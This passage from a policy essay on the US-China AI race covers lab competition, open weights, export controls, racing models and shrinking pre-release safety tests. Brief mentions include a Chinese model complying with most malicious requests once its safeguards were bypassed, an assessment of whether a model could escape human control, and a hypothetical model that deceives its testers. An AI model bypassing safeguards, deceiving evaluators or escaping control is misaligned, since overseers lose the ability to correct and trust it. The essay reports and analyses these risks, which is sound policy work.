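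The decision is also consistent with a slower kind of race. Officials might expect AI progress to continue for many years and want a secure supply of chips before they try to lead. By refusing the H200, China would then give up some ground now for a stronger position later. In either case, the policy did not push Chinese labs to hurry in 2026. It may have slowed them, because engineers have to adapt their models to new hardware. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei to make its V4 models run on Ascend chips.

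Spreading AI widely could still help China compete at the frontier. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), cheap open models make it easier to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics. Companies that use AI this way learn where it fails and collect data about physical work, and their spending funds developers' next models.

### Why Chinese labs race anyway

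Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that he was still pursuing AGI, Jiang reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The state's interest in using AI in factories and hospitals has not stopped him from spending private money on that goal.

Chinese models are also close enough to the frontier for a race to make sense. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for coding web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). A win on one leaderboard doesn't make a model better overall, and in April 2026 Chan had put China's best models at least several months behind. But a lab that is months behind can hope to catch up, and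 in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team that knows it is behind takes more risk.

A lack of money and chips holds these labs back. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Chan. The four largest American spenders would spend Alibaba's three-year budget in about a month. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 raised roughly $23 billion, or about 13 days of the same four companies' planned spending. Smaller budgets limit how fast the Chinese labs can move but do not make the labs more willing to wait.

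Competition between AI developers inside China is intense. Lin calls it a "knife fight" and argues that market forces have driven China's progress in AI as much as state direction has. In May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4-Pro by 75 percent. The companies also hire away each other's researchers, sometimes for millions.

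Price wars could make racing worse by reducing what a lab earns if it doesn't come first. If they halved the value of each lab's ordinary business in Gan's model but left the prize unchanged, the prize share would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, and the racing hurdle from 8.3 to about 10.8 percent. That is enough to push three labs to the model's upper limit on capability research. This calculation applies Gan's formula and is not an estimate for China. Price wars can also leave fewer labs in the race by driving companies out of business. Lin notes that the 2024 price cuts reduced the number of competitors.

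Local governments work against that thinning. According to Lin, more than thirty provincial governments support rival AI companies, hoping to take credit for the next DeepSeek. Some support companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan justifies its investments by citing competition between regions, and does not mention national security or Beijing's strategy. Unlike a voucher for computing time, support from a province that wants a famous lab rewards developers for ranking above their rivals. It may also keep a weak developer in business after private investors would have stopped funding it. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats Chinese AI as a security threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models. In Gan's baseline, four labs are enough for the fastest possible race.

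China's industrial policy therefore affects racing differently at each level of government. National policy encourages developers to spread their models and use Chinese chips, neither of which requires them to reach the frontier first. Local policy helps keep the field crowded with labs, which is one of the main causes of racing in theoretical models of AI races. It is unclear how much the local money matters, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their own AI work and would probably compete just as hard without local funding.

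### If every lab published its findings

Most of the leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models. This could reduce racing, because a lab gains less from a discovery that its rivals will soon have too. Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together.

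If one of three such labs does less research and delays the shared frontier by a month, its rewards come a month later, and it loses 0.25 percent of everything it expects to own. Its chance of winning the prize stays at one in three because its rivals are delayed too. If each lab had its own frontier, the delay would also have reduced that chance, a loss worth another 2.5 percent.

The benefit of waiting is also larger. With a shared frontier there is only one source of hazard, so a month's delay by one lab removes as much hazard as a month's delay by the whole industry, rather than a third as much, as in the race. The lab accepts the delay if this amount is at least 0.25 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the race.

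That threshold is the same as under a common rule, so the labs slow down to the pace that is best for them jointly, without any agreement. In the baseline, average research falls from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent. If the prize contest were removed but the labs kept separate frontiers, research would take 0.33 percent of compute, because each lab would still ignore the danger it creates for the others.

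The result depends on labs sharing everything immediately, and Gan does not claim that they would keep doing so voluntarily. A lab that secretly held back one important finding would get ahead of the others. The model also counts only the effect of research on timing and danger, and leaves out that research is expensive. A lab might therefore leave research to its rivals and use their results for free. That would slow development further, but it would also give a lab doing most of the work a reason to stop publishing. Finally, the model does not cover misuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

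### How open Chinese labs are

Chinese releases fall well short of this case, because weights let a rival run a model, study it and train it further but do not reveal all the data and methods that produced it. The weights can still save a competitor a lot of work. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese labs built their early models on Meta's openly released Llama.

Real releases differ from Gan's assumption, first, because they are delayed. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised the weights within days, but a lab may have used the underlying discoveries privately for months before announcing a model. If it could keep a three-month lead this way, Gan's formula implies that its odds against each rival would improve by about 25 percent, and its chance of beating two of them would rise from 33 to 38 or 39 percent. A year's lead would raise that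 chance to 55 percent. Sharing findings late therefore weakens the contest but does not end it.

Labs also keep some of their best work private. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, as Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). ByteDance opens only some of its models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites technicians at Moonshot who said that the research team preferred open releases while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. Whether to release a model openly is therefore a commercial choice that a lab can reverse.

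Government support for openness has similar limits. Beijing made open-source code a priority in its 2021 Five-Year Plan because it expected sharing to speed up technology, which is the opposite of the effect in Gan's model. Labs also have their own reasons to publish, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains. Open models attract investors and talented staff, and a lab with too few chips to serve many customers loses less by letting them run the model themselves. A lab that publishes to win investors is still competing, and it may hurry to release a model before a rival gets the attention.

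The largest gap in Gan's model is that it leaves out foreign labs. American developers can learn from the weights that Chinese labs publish, but they keep most of their own work secret. Even if every Chinese lab shared everything at once, an American lab could still pull ahead, and the contest between the two countries would continue. Gan acknowledges the omission and notes that sharing among domestic labs alone would require some way to keep foreigners out.

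Chinese officials have considered restricting foreign access to the country's AI models. From June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai), and one option was to keep the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, judged that they would not end open-weight releases (*AI Safety in China*). If the government did keep the best models in China, the effect on racing would depend on whether labs shared them only with each other, which would bring them closer to Gan's case, or stopped publishing them, which would take them further from it.

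### Safety work at Chinese labs

Until recently, Chinese labs often made commitments about safety but rarely published evidence of their safety work. Seventeen companies have signed voluntary commitments coordinated by the country's AI Industry Alliance, according to China Daily, and 13 signed separate commitments on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (AI Safety in China). But in an analysis that Thorbecke cites, only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. This figure is a better measure of openness about safety than of effort, because a lab may test a model without publishing the results, and Chinese developers have to file public AI services with regulators before launch.

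Tests by state bodies have left gaps as well. CAICT, a government research institute, began a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included topics such as whether models seek power, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). Another issue of *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

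In early 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so the increase is weak evidence of what companies spend on safety.

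In October 2026, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, created a team for alignment and preparedness and began recruiting ten researchers (AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026)). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* describes it as the first department of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. Ten people are few for a company of ByteDance's size, though the number covers only new hires.

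Tencent published an 81-page report on Hy4 that included outside evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

Two companies went further and gave up some capability. Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks (Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*), and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These decisions are better evidence than a document that a company will risk losing business for safety, because customers may prefer a rival's more capable model. Zhipu's staged release had a different drawback, because careful checks before publication lengthen the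 time a lab has its findings to itself. Such checks reduce misuse, but they also move open-weight labs further from the immediate sharing in Gan's model.

Thorbecke attributes the change to pressure from abroad and at home. Debate about extreme risks has grown in the United States, and Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. In September 2026, a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework explicitly added loss of control to its list of risks. Thorbecke also argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to prevent AI from escaping control, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten the Party's hold on power. China may therefore restrain its AI industry while also promoting it.

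So far, officials have restricted what models can do and how companies test and release them, but they have not tried to slow development. Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown in September, and neither government agreed to one when Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington later that month, as Lee reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

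## Do export controls buy time for safety or push rivals to take more risk?

Even without an agreement to slow down together, the United States can try to widen its lead over China by limiting China's access to chips. A developer that is far enough ahead could stop to test and fix a model without losing first place. But a country that falls behind may take more risk to catch up, and export controls do not require the leader to use the extra time for safety.

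### From the first controls to the H200

The controls began in October 2022, and BIS extended them several times. In its last days, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion rule, which governed sales of AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A former State Department official quoted by Reuters said this let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence. The Commerce Department closed the gap with new guidance in May 2026. By then, hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached Chinese-linked businesses abroad, according to one industry source in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese firms abroad*. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

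Meanwhile, the US government relaxed its rules for the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still powerful enough to train advanced models. In December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with a 25 percent payment going to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales. In January, it switched to deciding case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

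According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an exporter seeking a license must show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States has checked the product. None of these conditions concerns the safety of models that the buyer trains. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS later pressed staff to approve sales faster.

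AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips. But Beijing, which wanted to promote Chinese chips, withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, enough to fill six of the EU's larger planned gigafactories. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

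The November 2026 rule on remote access addressed a gap in the controls on physical exports, which had not stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) reports that data centres abroad that serve companies from countries such as China must now identify their end users. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers them likely routes for diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries. By December 2026, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips while keeping a legal route for selling the H200.

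### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the compute gap differ, partly because they measure different things. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before the H200 approval, the blogger Scott Alexander puts America's total compute at about ten times China's. He also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the United States allowed large exports of advanced chips.

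Anthropic's *2028* (2026) imagines one future in which America keeps a commanding lead and another in which China catches up. It cites an analysis of chip production that projected Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers. The production figures also leave out the American chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent.

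The lead in models is shorter than these ratios suggest. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated it at "at least several months", close to Chan's estimate and the AI Futures Project's four to eight months. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a lead of four to eight months corresponds to a compute advantage of only about 1.5 to 5 times.

Several factors could explain the mismatch. American labs use much of their compute to serve customers, so their advantage in training compute may be smaller than their advantage in total compute. Anthropic also blames smuggling, rented chips and the distillation of American models. The lead itself is uncertain because developers sometimes hold back their strongest models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

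### Did the controls slow China down or spur it on?

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that the controls slowed them. According to Anthropic, leading Chinese labs say a lack of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want permission to import chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the labs' small budgets and use of rented chips abroad are also consistent with one.

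Some critics argue that chip shortages forced Chinese engineers to find methods that need less compute. Alexander replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary miscount the chips. Anthropic adds that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which require compute. Alexander also finds it inconsistent that people who believe chip shortages strengthen Chinese labs rarely conclude that expensive safety rules would strengthen American ones.

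The controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that they could speed up China's production of advanced chips and reorganise supply chains in ways that make future controls less effective. Anthropic correctly answers that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, but a government can pursue an old aim more urgently after losing access to imports. Beijing's reluctance to take the H200 fits Ding's warning, although it does not prove that the controls caused that reluctance.

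Export controls could do both, at different times. They probably slowed Chinese labs in the first years, but they also strengthened the case for a domestic chip industry that could eventually make the controls useless. Alexander expects that to take a decade or more. Nobody has measured how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so nobody knows how many months of the American lead came from them.

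For export controls to help safety, the lead they create has to exist when dangerous systems arrive. Ding notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's later scenarios moved the date to 2028. If the most dangerous systems come in the next few years, even a temporary slowdown in China could be valuable, but if AI takes another ten years to change the balance of power, China may have replaced the American chips by then.

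### The case for a long lead

Suppose an American developer finds that its newest model deceives its testers, and fixing it would take six months. If a Chinese lab is four months behind, it could be two months ahead by the time the fix is done. If the Chinese lab is 18 months behind, the American developer could finish the fix and still lead by a year.

Anthropic similarly expects that if Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries will release new models sooner and skip sensible tests, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. It also believes China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States were well ahead.

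The length of the lead would greatly affect what a common rule could do. In Gan's scenario, slowing to the best joint pace adds 51 months to the labs' development time. A 24-month lead would cover almost half of that, and an eight-month lead about a sixth.

Amodei has also warned about the danger of losing the lead. In the essay Ding quotes, he wrote that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses of the technology. This helps explain why he combined his September 2026 call for pacing with a request for stronger chip controls. If a Chinese lead would be a disaster, the United States can accept a delay only when China is too far behind to take advantage of it.

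Alexander argues that many safety measures need hardly any lead. He considers rules requiring the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for abilities such as designing biological weapons. The organisations METR and Apollo Research do similar testing on yearly budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million. A large lab might pay $25 million for the same work, about a thousandth of his low estimate for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would be most of the burden, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. Outside audits and tracking where chips are might add another 1 percent.

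The 1 or 2 percent is an increase in training costs, not a loss of that share of the lead. Alexander calculates that a 2 percent increase would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, that would shorten the lead by only three to six days. By the same conversion, the large chip exports he warns about, which would cut the advantage from ten times to two, would shorten it by 8 to 17 months.

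Some of these rules might even lengthen the lead. Requiring labs to secure their models makes it harder for Chinese spies to steal them, and chip tracking would help stop smuggling. But Alexander's estimate covers inexpensive rules, and he accepts that stricter ones could cost more. The estimate is also of little use for judging pacing, where delay is the purpose of the policy and a six-month wait uses up six months of lead, however little the tests cost.

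Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites Armstrong and colleagues, who found that the effect of adding rivals depends on how much teams know and how important capability is. He also argues that stricter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if monitoring devices on chips became a way to verify an agreement. The controls might then give the United States more time to be cautious on its own while making a joint slowdown harder.

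### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models how a country's position in a race affects the risks it takes. In the model, two states compete to use a technology that could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

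A more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is the enmity between the states. These are the values Armstrong and colleagues used, each lowered by one.

A simplified example shows why the laggard's choice depends on both enmity and capability. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Each time it uses its best version, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 60 percent chance that nothing happens. A quarter of the attempts that settle the race therefore end in disaster, so the laggard gains by trying if it considers losing more than a quarter as bad as a disaster (e above 0.25).

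Now suppose the laggard is much less capable and has only a 2 percent chance of winning, with the same 10 percent chance of disaster. Five out of six attempts that end in either a win or a disaster would then be disasters. The laggard would gamble only if it considered losing almost as bad as a disaster (e above about 0.83). A laggard that is far behind therefore usually gives up, whereas a capable one cuts corners if it hates its rival.

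In the full model, the leader reacts too. If the laggard is likely to act recklessly, the leader may take more risk to win before the laggard causes a disaster. The race can then become safer if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too weak to gamble, catching up makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.

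Enmity is the only factor in the model that never makes the race safer when it increases, because a state takes a shared risk only to avoid losing. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, the United States is developing a new weapon. Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to build it first, since an American lead does not threaten Britain much, but Russia might.

These results imply that the effect of a chip control depends on how far it sets China back. A control could increase danger if it turned China from an equal competitor into a capable laggard, but reduce it if it left China with almost no chance of winning. Chinese labs in 2026 looked more like capable laggards, since they were months behind and had released models close to the American frontier. Smuggling, renting and distillation make it harder to push them further back. The controls could also increase enmity if Chinese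 officials see them as an attempt to keep their country weak.

China's national programmes, however, mostly aim to spread AI through the economy. A government with that aim may not think losing a race to general AI would be nearly as bad as a disaster, which would put it outside the model's most dangerous case. The model can compare a close race with an unequal one, but because it gives both states the same fixed rate of learning, it cannot show what happens when a chip control slows one side's progress. It also describes states deciding whether to use a strategic technology, not companies deciding how much to test a product.

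Evidence from the industry is consistent with laggards taking more risk. In a US government evaluation cited by Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The difference could come from pressure to catch up, but also from less experience, smaller budgets or different priorities. Being behind does not make every lab take more risk in every respect. In 2026, Tencent and Moonshot deliberately limited some of their models' cyber abilities even though both companies were still behind.

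### Why safer technology can bring more risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the chance of disaster. Both states may avoid the most powerful version if it is very dangerous, but a modest improvement can make it safe enough to be worth the gamble. Economists use the term risk compensation for when people respond to a safer activity by doing it more often or with less care.

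The table follows one of their examples, in which enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The overall chances of disaster are calculated from the model's rules.

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version (%) | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Both wait at first, and use a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4 |
| 18 | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use their best version if the laggard catches up | 9 |
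| 16 | Both use their most capable version immediately | 17 |
| 6 | Both use their most capable version immediately | 6 |

Reducing the danger of the best version from 21 to 16 percent more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster. Once both states are using that version, further safety improvements lower that chance, but in this example, even reducing the version's danger to 6 percent leaves the overall chance slightly higher than it was at the start.

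Safety work is more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity is high, because states that strongly fear losing will use a dangerous version of a technology anyway. When enmity is low, a small safety improvement is more likely to lead states to use a technology they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons, which major armies have been reluctant to use without human control. If engineers made these weapons somewhat safer, governments might deploy them while the remaining danger was still serious.

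Buying time for safety work could also increase risk. A country that used its lead to solve most of a safety problem might become confident enough to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. The extra time would reduce danger only if the work went far enough, or if a common rule kept developers from releasing the system too early. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait until they have a large improvement before sharing it with a rival, but they do not conclude that safety research is harmful.

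### An experiment with players who fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people take more risk when they are losing. The experiment paired paid volunteers recruited online, with each player representing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players secretly chose safe or unsafe development and then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

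The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. If both players chose the safe option, each received 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe option, each received 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

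At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Under these rules, players have a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, each player expects to earn 59 units if both always choose the safe option. If one player makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of losing it, and expects about 99 units. If both always choose the unsafe option, each expects about 7 units.

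Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices that 338 people in 172 pairs made from the second round onward. They had predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, but the rates were nearly the same, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time.

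The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing these results. If both players had chosen the safe option in the previous round, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34. One step would therefore raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 percent. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis did not account for players' first choices.

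The effect also depended on the players' previous choices. When a player had just chosen the unsafe option and the rival the safe one, the estimated effect reversed, and each step behind slightly lowered the chance of another unsafe choice. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option. The paper's title therefore states the effect more strongly than the data support.

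A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. After a rival made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise an even chance to about 65 percent. This suggests that one careless competitor may make another careless, whoever is ahead. But it does not prove cause and effect, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

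The rules are another reason not to apply the result directly to AI developers. A player who is too far behind to win faces no risk of a setback and earns more from every unsafe choice, so they should still choose the unsafe option. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard's mistake can destroy both countries, so a laggard with no chance of winning has a reason to stop.

The stakes and participants also differed greatly from those in the industry. Participants received £2 for taking part and up to £5 more, while a developer may risk its whole business and the lives of people outside it. Forty-four percent of the players were South African, and none had to answer to investors, regulators or colleagues. Every group faced the same competition for a prize, so the experiment can suggest how people behave during a race but not how much more safely they would act without one.

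Tests of AI models playing the same game do not provide a clear answer either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that they differed in how they responded to their position in the race. Some could repeat the rules correctly but struggled to track the race or calculate what a choice was worth.

### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Under the lead-time argument, export controls help safety only if a developer or government gives up some of its lead. A developer could delay its next training run until it understood a problem in its current model, or a government could require all the labs in its country to wait. A longer lead over foreign rivals makes either step easier to take, but each lab's domestic rivals remain as close as before.

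The limited release of Mythos Preview is one possible example. Anthropic gave selected partners access before offering a model with such strong hacking abilities more widely. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic probably gave up some sales by limiting the release, and having a model ahead of its rivals' may have made that easier. But restricting access to a finished model does not mean slowing work on the next one. Nor is there evidence that export controls enabled the limited release, since Anthropic's closest competitors were American.

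The US government has shown that it will give up some of its lead for reasons other than safety. It approved H200 sales in exchange for a payment and what the head of BIS called a stronger "American technology ecosystem", accepting that Chinese developers might get more compute. When Trump responded to the September 2026 call for a slowdown, he treated the lead as a reason to continue.

Anthropic recommends that the government tighten chip controls, stop distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies. These steps could lengthen democracies' lead, but none of them would require a developer to spend the extra months on safety. Unless a government decides in advance how long a lead is enough, its officials can treat any pause as a threat to that lead.

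## Have national policies changed when new models are released?

Release dates are public, so they are a good way to check whether policy has changed how fast developers move. Support for a national AI industry might lead to earlier releases. Governments may also delay a model, either deliberately because they fear misuse or unintentionally, for example by pressing a developer to train it on worse chips.

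### Shorter tests and more frequent releases

OpenAI allowed six months for safety testing of GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 it sometimes gave testers less than a week with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which cites the Financial Times. The information came from people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside, eight in total according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

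Documents from developers and testers show a similar fall. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect developers' and testers' disclosures about outside testing before release, then spot-checked the results. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months |
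| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most serious risks. Among the later models in the table, only GPT-5 came close, because METR received it four weeks before release. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take a long time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that short access can make evaluations less rigorous. But many developers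 do not disclose testing times, and a company may test a model itself for much longer than outsiders do.

The dates do not suggest that the Trump administration's policies caused the fall. METR had only six days to test o1-preview in September 2024, when President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force and DeepSeek had not yet released R1. GPT-5 came out shortly after the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and METR had longer to test it than o1-preview or GPT-4.5.

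Developers have also released models more often. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted flagship models from seven labs. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 and then 35. For all seven labs together, the gap shrank from 29 days to 8, partly because more labs had started releasing flagship models.

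More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster development. Segreto points out that labs used to save improvements for one large yearly release and now publish them in smaller steps. Release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single capability index, support this explanation. A new model took the top score on the index every 51 days on average in 2025 and every 45 days in the first half of 2026. This is a much smaller change than at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the gaps between releases halved.

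The top score has also risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, four months before President Trump returned to office. This trend shows no sign that his policies sped up American labs, but progress might have slowed without them.

The known reasons labs have hurried releases are commercial. City AM attributes OpenAI's shorter tests to competition from Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, but as a company whose open-weight models compete with OpenAI's. *From Code Red to Code Red*, in the newsletter div, describes a memo of 2 December 2025 in which Sam Altman declared a "code red" as Google's Gemini 3 Pro led a popular leaderboard. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days later. No developer appears to have said that it released a particular model sooner because of competition between countries.

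### The executive order of June 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began to influence release dates directly. Officials worried that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help attackers break into computer systems. Trump planned to sign an order on government review of such models on 21 May, but postponed it because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that David Sacks and technology executives had called Trump beforehand.

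The original order proposed a review of up to 90 days, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. This is the clearest case of concern about national competitiveness shortening a review. However, the 90-day review never took effect, and companies could have refused it, as they can the 30-day one.

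The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using secret tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models. It gave officials 60 days to design the process, so no procedure existed when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

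### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

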